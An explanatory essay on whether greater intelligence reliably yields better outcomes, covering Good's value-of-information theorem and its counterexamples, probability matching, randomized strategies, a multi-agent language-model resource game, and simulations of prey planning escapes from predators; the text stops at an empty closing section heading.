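# Does greater intelligence reliably lead to better outcomes in a predictable world?

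## The claim and what it takes for granted

Whether greater intelligence leads to better outcomes is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and its limits, and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The common answer is yes, because an intelligent agent (a person, animal, computer program or anything else that acts towards goals) can notice bad information and allow for it, and can foresee trouble and prepare for it. On this view, bad data and bad luck may slow the agent down but do not defeat it, as long as the world is predictable enough to learn from.

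The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early and fairly complete version of the argument. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. With the model it can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. An engineer can work out in advance that a bridge will bear a train, without building one bridge after another and sending a train over each. An animal that can represent danger before it comes can avoid it, where another animal would have to learn from repeated injury. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

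1. The world has regularities, so that similar causes tend to have similar effects.
2. An intelligent agent learns these regularities from experience.
3. It uses them to predict what each action open to it would lead to, and chooses accordingly.
4. Where it knows that some of its inputs are distorted, it corrects for the distortion.
5. Where it has warning of bad circumstances, it prepares for them.
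6. It therefore gets better outcomes than a less intelligent agent with the same goals and the same resources.

An outcome here is what actually happens, judged by the agent's own goals. The claim compares agents with equal resources because a less intelligent agent may well do better if it is richer, and that wouldn't show that intelligence doesn't help.

### Intelligence, models and planning

Computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what the definitions had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure adds up the agent's expected success in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. It gives simpler environments more weight, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit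 in its shortest description. The weights work as a prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees the evidence. Legg and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to their measure because those theorems treat all environments alike.

A definition of this kind nearly guarantees the conclusion, because if intelligence is the ability to reach goals, a more intelligent agent will reach more of them. But the definition covers many environments, and an agent usually has to live in one. Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess, yet it would beat nearly any generally intelligent opponent at chess. The definition therefore leaves open whether an ability that helps across many environments also helps in the agent's own. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) makes a related distinction. It treats intelligence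 as two abilities together, predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions, and an agent may have much of one and little of the other.

In this argument, a model is an agent's internal picture of how the world works, which it uses to predict what each action would lead to. A model need not look like the thing it represents. Craik's example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations the way tides do. Craik also pointed out that every working model is an analogy, so it is bound to break down somewhere.

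Planning means choosing an action by predicting the likely consequences of several options, and the horizon is how far ahead the agent predicts or plans. Legg and Hutter illustrate both with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. All rewards halve each round. An agent that looks one round ahead always rests. An agent that looks two rounds ahead climbs and collects more than five times as much reward over those two rounds. The horizon an agent needs depends on the task. Five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but far too few for chess.

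A longer horizon also demands a better model. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proved a precise version of this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in order, and whose chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction *δ*. They offer this agent a series of either-or goals. Each choice gives away which of the two the agent is better placed to achieve, and from enough such choices an observer can reconstruct the agent's implicit estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. The error in that estimate is at most

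√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If an event has a true probability of 50% and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 10 percentage points when *n* is 51 and at most 1 point when *n* is 5,001. Agents that optimize only for the immediate next step do not necessarily contain such a model.

The theorem shows that an agent that can reach distant goals must have a good model of its world, but not that an intelligent agent will acquire one. It also allows the model to have large relative errors about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, the permitted error at *n* = 51 is about 0.6 percentage points, six times the probability itself, so a highly competent agent may not know that a rare disaster is possible. The proof also assumes that the environment's rules never change, that the agent observes the environment in full, and that every situation can be reached from every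 other. The last assumption excludes death and any other loss that the agent cannot undo. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent observes only in part.

Three more terms describe the world rather than the agent. Forewarning is information about a coming event that arrives early enough to act on. A lawful world is governed by fixed regularities, whether or not anyone can find them. A learnable world is one whose regularities an agent can find with the data and computing power it has. A world can easily be lawful without being learnable. As Legg and Hutter note, a sequence of digits may pass every available test for randomness and still follow a deeper rule, and one could even construct such a sequence on purpose. An agent that doesn't know the rule can predict the digits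 no better than coin tosses. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, are also lawful but hard to forecast.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

The claim that greater intelligence reliably leads to better outcomes can mean three things. The first is that the more intelligent agent's choices have a higher expected outcome, given what the agent knows. The expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The second is that more intelligent agents actually get better outcomes on average over many real cases. The third is that the more intelligent agent's choices turn out better every time.

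Greater intelligence does not produce a better outcome every time, as an example from Legg and Hutter shows. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no doesn't. The questioner then moves on to the next note. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time. The player cannot know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. The intelligent player says yes and dies, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed that yes earns money may say no and live. The intelligent player made no error, because nothing in the first twelve rounds suggested the danger. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions one would expect to be most likely to succeed, and that these actions can still fail.

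The same game shows the difference between "better as judged beforehand" and "better in fact". If questioners of this sort were common, and most such tables had a gun at round 13, players who trusted the simple pattern would die more often than players who answered at random, even though each had chosen well given what they had seen. The judgement made beforehand depends on the agent's own probabilities, while how well the choice turns out depends on how well those probabilities fit the world. The statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected outcome is about the judgement made beforehand.

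### Predicting the winner without the moves

"Better on average in fact" is an empirical prediction, and one can make it without knowing how the better agent will achieve the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, explains this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the moves of the former world champion Garry Kasparov from those of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and would guess the same move for either of them in any position. But he expects a game between them to end in a winning position for Kasparov. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on those positions than on draws and losses, so one lost game would not refute the belief.

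Yudkowsky's other example is a passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. That confidence assumes that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough, and knows the city. If the driver does not know the city, the confidence is unjustified, however clever the driver is.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected in the comments that people can also predict where a pinball will end up without being able to follow its path, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that the ball would end up somewhere else if someone raised the hole or put a barrier around it. A third compared Kasparov with a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off as the weather requires, so one can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. On this account, a system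 has a goal if its actions vary with the circumstances while the result stays the same. But a thermostat needs hardly any intelligence to get its result, since it has only one quantity to control and a reliable means of controlling it.

Chess is a kind environment in much the same way. The rules never change, and players can see the whole board and have time to think. But most environments contain something the agent cannot predict at all.

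### Guessing cards

*Lawful Uncertainty*, also by Yudkowsky, takes up a case in which part of the world is simply random. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had described experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which people guessed, card after card, whether the next one would be red or blue. Seventy per cent of the cards were blue and their order was random. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70% of the time. Most people instead guessed blue about as often as blue came up, a habit that psychologists call probability matching. A person who does this is right on 70% of the blue cards and 30% of the red ones:

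0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%.

More generally, someone who guesses blue a fraction *q* of the time scores 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. The score rises with *q*, so it is highest when every guess is blue. In one experiment, people who earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials still predicted the more common event only 76% of the time. With 70% blue cards, guessing blue that often would score about 60%.

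Yudkowsky concludes that an unpredictable environment is no reason to behave unpredictably. A person who knows that blue is more likely on every card gains nothing by sometimes betting against blue. Even the best possible guesser scores only 70%, the same as someone who says "blue" every time out of habit.

Why people match is less clear. Dawes thought they could not accept that the order was unpredictable, while Yudkowsky suspects they never think of guessing blue every time. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) gave people and Guinea baboons very similar tasks with two or three shapes, one of which won 70% of the time. With two shapes, people matched or chose the winning shape only somewhat more often than that. With three, they tended to choose it consistently. The baboons chose it consistently in both versions,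 at least as long as they lost their food for a wrong choice. Saldana and colleagues think people were looking for a pattern, which is easy with two shapes but laborious with three. In earlier experiments they cite, people who matched when there was no pattern did better than others once there was one.

If that is right, the habit of looking for patterns helps people find laws where they exist but loses them money where there are none left to find, and the baboons do better because they lack it. Pattern-hunting is probably not the full explanation, though. Rubinstein (2002) had students guess the colours of five cards in five sealed envelopes, all at once, so they had no earlier results to study. Only 42% of one class and 38% of another named the most common colour for every envelope.

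### Four assumptions

The argument holds only if the world follows regular patterns, at least in part. The order of the cards follows no rule, but the 70% share of blue is a regularity. Someone who always guesses blue will be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

The claim also requires the laws to be learnable. For example, a questioner who always shoots in round 13 follows a fixed rule, but nothing in the first twelve rounds reveals it.

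The agent's model has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough over the relevant time horizon for the agent to rank the better action above the worse one. More experience often improves a model, but no amount of data can lead the agent to the truth if the model is misspecified, meaning that it leaves the truth out altogether. For example, a driver who is certain that the airport is still at its old site will go to the wrong place, however well they plan the route.

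The agent must also have the time and means to act. Craik's animal benefits from anticipating danger only if it can still run or hide when the danger comes.

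## A bet and a weather report

Neth uses a horse race in *Rational Aversion to Information* to show what free information is worth. Two horses, A and B, will race tomorrow, and a bettor thinks they are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse comes first and loses $2 if it doesn't. The bettor can also stay out and neither win nor lose. Without more information, a bet on either horse has an expected outcome of ½ × $1 − ½ × $2 = −$0.50, so the bettor does best to stay out.

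Suppose the bettor can hear an accurate weather report before deciding. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and B has the same chance in sunshine. After a report of rain, a bet on A has an expected value of ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2 = $0.25, as does a bet on B after a report of sunshine. Listening to the report therefore raises the bettor's expected outcome from zero to 25 cents. The bettor will still lose one race in four on average, and would have done better not to bet on those races.

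### Good's theorem

Good showed in 1967 that the same holds for decisions in general. If an agent maximizes its expected outcome, taking in free information before choosing never lowers that expected outcome, and raises it unless one action would be best whatever the information turned out to be. Information is free if getting it takes no money or time, gives up no opportunity, and doesn't change the options or their payoffs.

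The idea is older than Good's paper. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it on two manuscript pages in the 1920s. The statistician Leonard Savage proved another version in 1954. According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Savage thought the result almost obvious, since a person can always ignore an observation.

The proof is easiest to follow with the expected outcome of each action in each kind of weather:

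| | Rain | Sunshine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | $0.25 | −$1.25 | −$0.50 |
| Bet on B | −$1.25 | $0.25 | −$0.50 |
| Stay out | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A bettor who chooses now has to pick one row and gets its average, and the best of the three averages is $0. Hearing the weather report first lets the bettor pick the best entry in each column, and those two entries average $0.25.

For the general case, let *p*(*k*) be the probability of receiving report *k*, and *V*(*a*, *k*) the expected outcome of action *a* given that report. Let *a\** be the best action for someone who has to choose now. Then, for every report *k*,

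max*ₐ* *V*(*a*, *k*) ≥ *V*(*a\**, *k*),

because *a\** is itself one of the actions available after the report. Multiplying both sides by *p*(*k*) and adding up over all the reports gives

Σ*ₖ* *p*(*k*) max*ₐ* *V*(*a*, *k*) ≥ Σ*ₖ* *p*(*k*) *V*(*a\**, *k*) = max*ₐ* Σ*ₖ* *p*(*k*) *V*(*a*, *k*).

The left side is the expected outcome of listening first, and the right side is the expected outcome of choosing now. In words, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. (A blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, states this step backwards.) Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to taxation. A government that chooses the best tax regime for each state separately can't do worse overall than it would with one regime for the whole country.

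A bettor gains from the forecast only by betting differently after different reports. One who hears the forecast but doesn't know that A runs well in the rain gains nothing from it, so the theorem gives a clear reason why the ability to learn and predict should improve outcomes.

### A report that may be wrong

Real forecasts make mistakes, and so do honest witnesses. Suppose the report is right with probability *r*, whatever the weather. After a report of rain, A's chance of winning is ¾*r* + ¼(1 − *r*) = ¼ + *r*/2. A bet that wins with probability *w* is worth *w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 2, so following the report is worth

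3(¼ + *r*/2) − 2 = 1.5*r* − 1.25.

This is positive only if *r* is above 5/6. A bettor who follows a report that is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents a race on average. Betting against the report is worth 0.25 − 1.5*r*, which is positive if *r* is below 1/6. The table compares a listener who trusts the report completely with one who knows how accurate it is:

| Accuracy of the report | Trusts it completely | Knows its accuracy |
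|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 80% | −$0.05 | $0 |
| 50% | −$0.50 | $0 |
| 0% | −$1.25 | $0.25 |

A report that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if the listener knows it is wrong, because the listener can bet the other way. To this extent, the familiar argument that an intelligent agent can correct for distorted inputs is right, but the agent cannot recover information that the report doesn't contain. If the report's accuracy is between 1/6 and 5/6, the listener does best not to bet.

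The listener also needs to know the direction of the distortion. Someone who thinks the forecaster is equally likely to always lie or always tell the truth can't learn anything about the weather from a single report. Over several races the problem goes away, because checking one report against the weather on race day is enough to find out which it is. A listener with a misspecified model that excludes the possibility of lying can't find this out by checking.

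The listener who trusts a coin-flip report (*r* = ½) expects to gain 25 cents a race but loses 50 cents on average. A bettor who never heard a forecast wouldn't have bet, and so would have lost nothing. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the report was worth hearing according to the listener's own probabilities. The listener misjudged the forecaster, so thinking harder about the horses wouldn't have helped.

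### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Good took for granted that the agent will update by conditionalization, meaning that after it learns something, its new probabilities are its old probabilities conditional on what it learned. Neth points out that the proof also requires the agent to be certain beforehand that it will update this way.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, again winning $1 or losing $2. She may watch the first toss before deciding. Watching can't help her, because the tosses are independent. But she thinks there is a probability *ε* that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and, having seen heads, become 90% sure of tails. She would then make a bet that is really worth −$0.50. The expected value of watching is −*ε*/2, so she should look away. This is true even if she would have reasoned perfectly, because she isn't sure that she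 would.

In a second version, the first toss is informative. The coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one head Ann should give another head a probability of 2/3. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. At a probability of 2/3, the small bet is worth 33 cents on average and the large one −$2, but if Ann overreacts and becomes more than 90% sure of heads, she will prefer the large one. (Neth has her exactly 90% sure, which makes the two bets look equally good to her.) If she overreacts with probability *ε*, watching the first toss is worth (1 − *ε*)/3 − 2*ε* dollars, which is negative once *ε* exceeds 1/7. Watching therefore benefits an agent that reasons well enough to keep *ε* below 1/7, but a worse reasoner would be right to refuse the information.

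Neth also proves that for any agent with the slightest doubt about its updating, there is some possible choice in which free information has a negative expected value. The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which action is best. Neth thinks this result explains why sensible people turn down some medical tests, check their investments less often than they could, and avoid manipulative people who tell them only true things.

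Skyrms had already made the assumption explicit, with the example of a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms defends the theorem by showing that the agent need not conditionalize on definite evidence, as long as it trusts its own future opinions. If it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability of 30%, it must give the claim 30% under that supposition now. Ulysses doesn't trust his future opinions in this way, because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe and doesn't regard that as a reason to think they are. On Skyrms's account, hearing the song isn't learning, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

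Ann's case falls outside the theorem for the same reason. Whether a rational agent can be in her position remains in dispute, but Neth has the stronger case. A stroke or a drug could impair an agent's reasoning by tomorrow, so whether it will reason well then is an empirical question. The agent would need very good evidence to rule out such impairment completely, and it is hard to see where that evidence could come from.

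### Not knowing what one has learned

The proof also requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true. Rain and sunshine form a partition, but Ahmed and Salow describe a case, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which the evidence doesn't form one. A clock with no marks on its face has a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A viewer who glances at it can place the hand to within one position on either side. If the hand points at 53, the viewer learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

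Two of those three numbers are even, so the viewer now thinks "even" has a probability of 2/3. A ticket that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is even looks like a good buy, but it loses, because 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, with "odd" and "even" swapped when the true number is even. Anyone who looks first is certain to lose 60 cents, and can work this out in advance. Without looking, they would give each ticket a 50% chance of paying and buy neither.

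The viewer could escape the trap by reasoning that only position 53 gives the evidence "52, 53 or 54". But that requires knowing exactly what the evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow think a glance doesn't provide this. One could object that people always know what their evidence is. They answer that this is far from obvious, whereas Good's theorem was supposed to be a platitude. Another objection is that a real viewer would probably put most confidence in the middle position. With 80% on 53 and 10% on each neighbour, the viewer would buy the right ticket and win. At these prices, the trap works only if the two neighbours together get more than 60%.

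Ahmed and Salow replace the theorem with a weaker rule: an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question, and should look first when looking is a way to do that. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, defends a version for "resolute" agents, who are certain to follow whichever plan was best beforehand. In the clock example, that plan is to glance and then bet against whatever seems likelier, just as the bettor would bet against a known liar's word. It wins 40 cents every time, but following it would take unusual discipline because the agent has to bet against its own opinion at the moment of choice.

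Some agents don't have precise probabilities. Wheeler, for example, would pay at most €10 for a ticket worth €100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, but would not sell one for less than €90, and no single probability fits both prices. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not hold for such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Some defenders of standard decision theory count this against the alternatives. Neth replies that this objection fails because standard agents who doubt their own updating also refuse free information.

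### When looking changes the situation

Tomorrow's weather does not depend on who hears the forecast, but in other cases finding out changes the outcome. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. In Schwarz's "Crime Novel", someone who looks up the villain before choosing between a crime novel and a biography spoils the novel. A reader of the post replied that reading a novel knowing the ending is a different act from reading it without knowing.

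Cases in which someone has predicted whether the agent will look are harder, and how to judge them depends on the decision theory. Evidential decision theory values an act by what you would expect if you learned you had done it, while causal decision theory values it only by what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expects a person to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the person also to take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the million. If the predictor first offers a free look inside, people who follow this theory should decline. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms accepts that the theorem fails here and argues that it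 holds in causal decision theory.

Schwarz disagrees, with two examples judged by causal decision theory. In "Rain", a person can take a black box or a white one, and may first look out the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the person would look, or $2 in the white box if she predicted that they wouldn't, and has left the other box empty. The person thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If they don't look, they take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If they look, they become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which by their earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents. The rain has nothing to do with the money, but finding out about it lowers the expected outcome. It also lowers the actual outcome, because the predictor is reliable and so people who look mostly leave with $1, while those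 who don't mostly leave with $2.

"Middle Knowledge" describes a case in which a psychologist has worked out which box a person would pick without any evidence, and has put $1 in it. Someone who saw the money go in offers the person a note about which box it is in, and the person is 90% confident that the note is true. The person is sure to get the dollar if they ignore the note, but if they read it they will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

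A defender of the theorem can reply that the person in "Rain" learns two things, the weather and the fact that they looked, and that only the second does harm. Schwarz explains "Crime Novel" in a similar way, arguing that anyone who learns an answer also learns that they know it, so the things one might learn never form a partition in realistic cases. That seems logically right, but in most decisions the fact that one has looked doesn't affect the payoffs. It matters when someone else has acted on a prediction about whether one would look, or is about to respond to the fact that one has.

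### Being known to know

Wheeler retells a game, devised by the economist Martin Osborne, that doesn't require a predictor. Two players are in one of two equally likely states and don't know which. The first player can cooperate or refuse. Refusing gives the first player a sure payoff of 1 and the second at most 1.5. If the first player cooperates, the second can take a sure option that pays both players 2, or choose one of two gambles. The state determines which gamble pays the second player 3 and which pays nothing. Either gamble leaves the first player with nothing.

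If neither player knows the state, a gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the second player prefers the sure 2. The first player foresees this and cooperates, and both get 2. If the second player learns the state, and the first player knows this, the second player would pick the winning gamble. The first player foresees this and refuses to cooperate, so the better-informed second player gets at most 1.5.

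The information itself was valuable, because a second player who learned the state in secret would get 3. The second player loses because the first player knows they have it. Savage's point that one can always ignore an observation doesn't help, because the second player would have to persuade the first that they will take 2 when they could get 3. The second player would lose just as much if the first knew they were clever enough to work out the state from clues.

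Used-car dealers have had this problem. The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that buyers who know the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones will refuse to pay the price of a good one, so the market in good cars can collapse. Dealers got around this by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which gave buyers some of the same information.

### Worse than random

A listener who trusts a habitual liar loses $1.25 a race, while someone who picks a horse by tossing a coin loses only 50 cents. Yudkowsky's essay *Worse Than Random* (2008) argues that whenever adding randomness improves a method, the method must have been doing worse than chance, and anyone who knows this should be able to use that knowledge to do better than chance. A listener who knows enough to switch to a coin toss, for example, also knows enough to bet against the liar.

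Yudkowsky's example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it. Trying combinations at random takes 160,000 attempts on average, while trying them in order takes about 80,000 because the program never repeats a combination.

Yudkowsky allows an exception for opponents who can predict the agent. A follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, gives the example of playing rock-paper-scissors against a smarter opponent who knows how the player chooses. Any predictable method will lose, whereas a player who chooses at random wins a third of the games. Yudkowsky explains that randomness makes the opponent's intelligence useless without making the player any cleverer.

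Some readers thought the exception was much larger. One wrote in a 2012 discussion, *SEQ RERUN: Worse Than Random*, that for some problems a randomized program provably beats every non-random one. *The Power of Noise* accepts that a non-random strategy is always best when an agent knows the probabilities in its environment, but argues that randomizing can protect an agent that doesn't know them, even if it has no opponent.

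Yudkowsky's follow-up had already responded to a proof of this kind. A program combines the yes-or-no predictions of *n* experts and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, a program that always follows the weighted majority makes at most 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*) mistakes. A program that guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, makes at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n* mistakes on average. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, these limits are 33 and 19 mistakes. Yudkowsky replies that both are guarantees for the worst case, as if the data were chosen by an opponent who could foresee everything except the random guesses. If the opponent also had a copy of the random numbers, guessing at random would lose its advantage. Yudkowsky expects the majority version to do better in an ordinary environment.

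Both sides can be right because they are comparing different things. A lower worst-case guarantee is worth having for an agent that cannot rule out the worst case. At the racetrack, a stranger who could tell whether the listener would follow the tip or reverse it could make the listener lose $1.25 a race under either policy. The listener could still decline to bet, an option that players of rock-paper-scissors don't have.

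### Many agents and one resource

Agents can also spoil each other's predictions without being opponents in this sense. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a resource that only some of them could use at once, as drivers of electric cars compete for charging points. The capacity ranged from one place to six. In each round, the agents saw how many had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and each model forecast the next number. If demand stayed within capacity, agents that had tried to use the resource gained a point and those that had held back lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

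Johnson compared five populations of agents. In the simplest, agents chose independently at random. In the second, they used identical models and learned from their results. In the third, they used different models but didn't learn. The fourth combined different models with learning, and in the fifth, agents also formed groups. Agents learned by adjusting how far they followed their model's forecast or went against it. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least and the identical learners overloaded it most. When it had room for more than about 60%, the two most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it.

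Johnson attributes the overloads to herding. Agents that draw the same lesson from the same history tend to act together, and if all seven do, demand swings between zero and seven places. The groups, typically two with three agents each and one agent alone, limited those swings, so they helped when places were scarce. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, but Johnson reports that the larger and more capable models did worse in a related experiment with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

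Some individuals did well while the population as a whole did badly. When the resource had only one place, the agents in the grouped population that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, although the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. With so few rounds free of overload, most of these wins must have come from holding back while others crowded in. The game counts that as a win, even though the agent goes without the resource.

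Another reason the simplest agents did well under scarcity is that Johnson used the capacity to set their chance of trying. It was the capacity divided by seven, so average demand matched the capacity exactly. The other agents did not know the capacity, although outside code used it to turn their forecasts into a probability of trying. When there is one place, seven agents that each try with probability 1/7 overload the resource in 26% of rounds. If each instead tossed a fair coin, which requires no knowledge of the capacity, they would overload it in 94% of rounds, slightly more often than the grouped learners did.

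## Prey that see a predator coming

An animal hunted by a predator has to act, and how much its intelligence helps may depend on how early it sees the predator. Mugan and MacIver (2020) studied this with a simulated chase in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*. They started from the fact that vertebrates could see much further once they moved from water to land about 380 million years ago.

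Light fades quickly in water. Mugan and MacIver calculate that an eye 20 mm across can make out a black disc 30 cm wide at up to 7.5 m in coastal water and up to about 800 m in daylight air, roughly a hundredfold difference. In very clear water, the same eye could see the disc at up to 52 m, about a fifteenth of the range in air.

A fish that sees about one body length ahead, and travels at about one body length a second, has around a second to decide what to do, and often less. MacIver and Finlay, in *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition*, describe attacks on larval zebrafish by dragonfly nymphs, in which a 15-millisecond difference in the predator's arrival separates likely survival from likely death. Fish have a giant nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, that starts an escape about 10 milliseconds sooner. Seeing the predator gives them hardly any forewarning, so they have no time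 to compare alternatives. An animal on land may see a predator early enough to consider what to do.

### The chase

The simulated arena is a 15-by-15 grid of squares. The prey starts in the middle of one side and survives if it reaches a safe square on the opposite side, at least fourteen moves away. The predator starts at a random place. Three times out of four it heads straight for the prey, and otherwise it moves at random. On half of its turns it covers two squares instead of one, so on average it is one and a half times as fast as the prey.

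Mugan and MacIver gave the prey one of two ways to choose its moves. Prey that act from habit choose from complete routes that led to safety in the past, favouring those that have worked well. They follow the chosen route to the end, whatever the predator does.

A prey animal that plans simulates its own possible moves, the predator's likely replies and what it would then see. It chooses a move, then plans again from the new position. When it can't see the predator, it keeps track of where the predator might be. Mugan and MacIver varied the number of future states that the prey could simulate before each move, up to a maximum of 5,000. Even at the maximum, the prey can examine only about six moves of a journey that takes at least fourteen, because four possible moves at each step produce 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences in six steps. It estimates what happens after that by simulating random moves.

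### Open water and open ground

The first set of trials imitated open water. The arena had no obstacles, the predator could always see the prey, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Survival rose with visual range but never went much above 10%. Extra planning did little for prey that could see only one square, but it helped more when prey could see further. A pilot version of the study, *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning* (Mugan and MacIver, 2018), also included prey that neither planned nor had habits to fall back on. None of them survived, however far they could see.

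But prey that acted from habit did about as well as the best planners at every visual range. On nearly all the successful routes in the open, the prey went to the edge of the arena and followed it to safety. An animal that already has such a route gains little by planning it again at every step.

Prey with long sight survived more often in the open when they planned more, but they did no better than prey that followed habits, which Mugan and MacIver had taken from the planners' successful runs. MacIver's statement that "there is no benefit to planning" in simple open or highly packed environments, quoted in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), is therefore too strong.

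### Where planning wins

For the trials on land, Mugan and MacIver generated 200 arenas with randomly placed obstacles. Predator and prey could now see any distance unless an obstacle stood between them. The measure of clutter was entropy, which for a share *p* of squares with obstacles equals

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The table converts the paper's three bands of entropy into approximate shares of the grid.

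| Clutter | Entropy | Squares with obstacles | Successful routes | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–0.3 | 0–5% | Much alike, along the edges | No significant difference |
| Medium | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Many and varied | Planning clearly better |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | One or two | No significant difference |

Survival was also highest at medium clutter, but it averaged no more than about 45%, even though the prey had a complete map and a good view and simulated 5,000 states before each move.

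Planning helps at medium clutter because several routes to safety are open and the best one depends on what the predator does. If the predator comes round the left of a group of obstacles, the prey should go right, so it needs to see the predator move before choosing. Planning prey also hid behind obstacles, shuffling back and forth because the simulation didn't let them stand still, and lured the predator to one side before escaping on the other. Prey that acted from habit couldn't respond to the predator because they had fixed their whole route at the start.

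Dense clutter leaves the prey few decisions to make. It also blocks the view, so prey on land are no better off than prey in murky water. Lucky or unlucky starting positions matter more in dense clutter. Some prey started in a nearly closed pocket with the predator next to them, and no plan could have saved them. In a few other trials, the predator had no path to the prey.

Mugan and MacIver then tested whether prey needed to see far by limiting their sight in the 30 arenas with the most varied successful routes. Prey that could see only one, three or five squares ahead survived much less often, and the complex hiding tactics disappeared. Even the best planners among them did no better than prey with unlimited sight that acted from habit. They often made fatal mistakes because they were planning for everywhere the predator might be rather than for its actual location.

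Prey didn't need to plan all the time, either. Mugan and MacIver built a third kind of prey that followed habits in poorly connected squares, such as those near walls and obstacles, and planned when it was about to cross a more open region. In arenas with both kinds of region, it survived about as often as prey that planned at every step. In a preliminary version of this test, reported in *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), such prey acted from habit 75% to 85% of the time, with a 9% decrease in survival. Most of the value of planning therefore came from planning before a few crossings of open ground.

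Mugan and MacIver compared the arenas with real habitats using lacunarity, a measure of how much the gaps in a landscape vary. The arenas where planning had an advantage resembled savanna, with patches of cover separated by open ground. Samples from the Okavango Delta in Botswana had lacunarity in the same range. Planning had no significant advantage in arenas that resembled coastal seabeds or coral reefs.

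### What the simulation takes for granted

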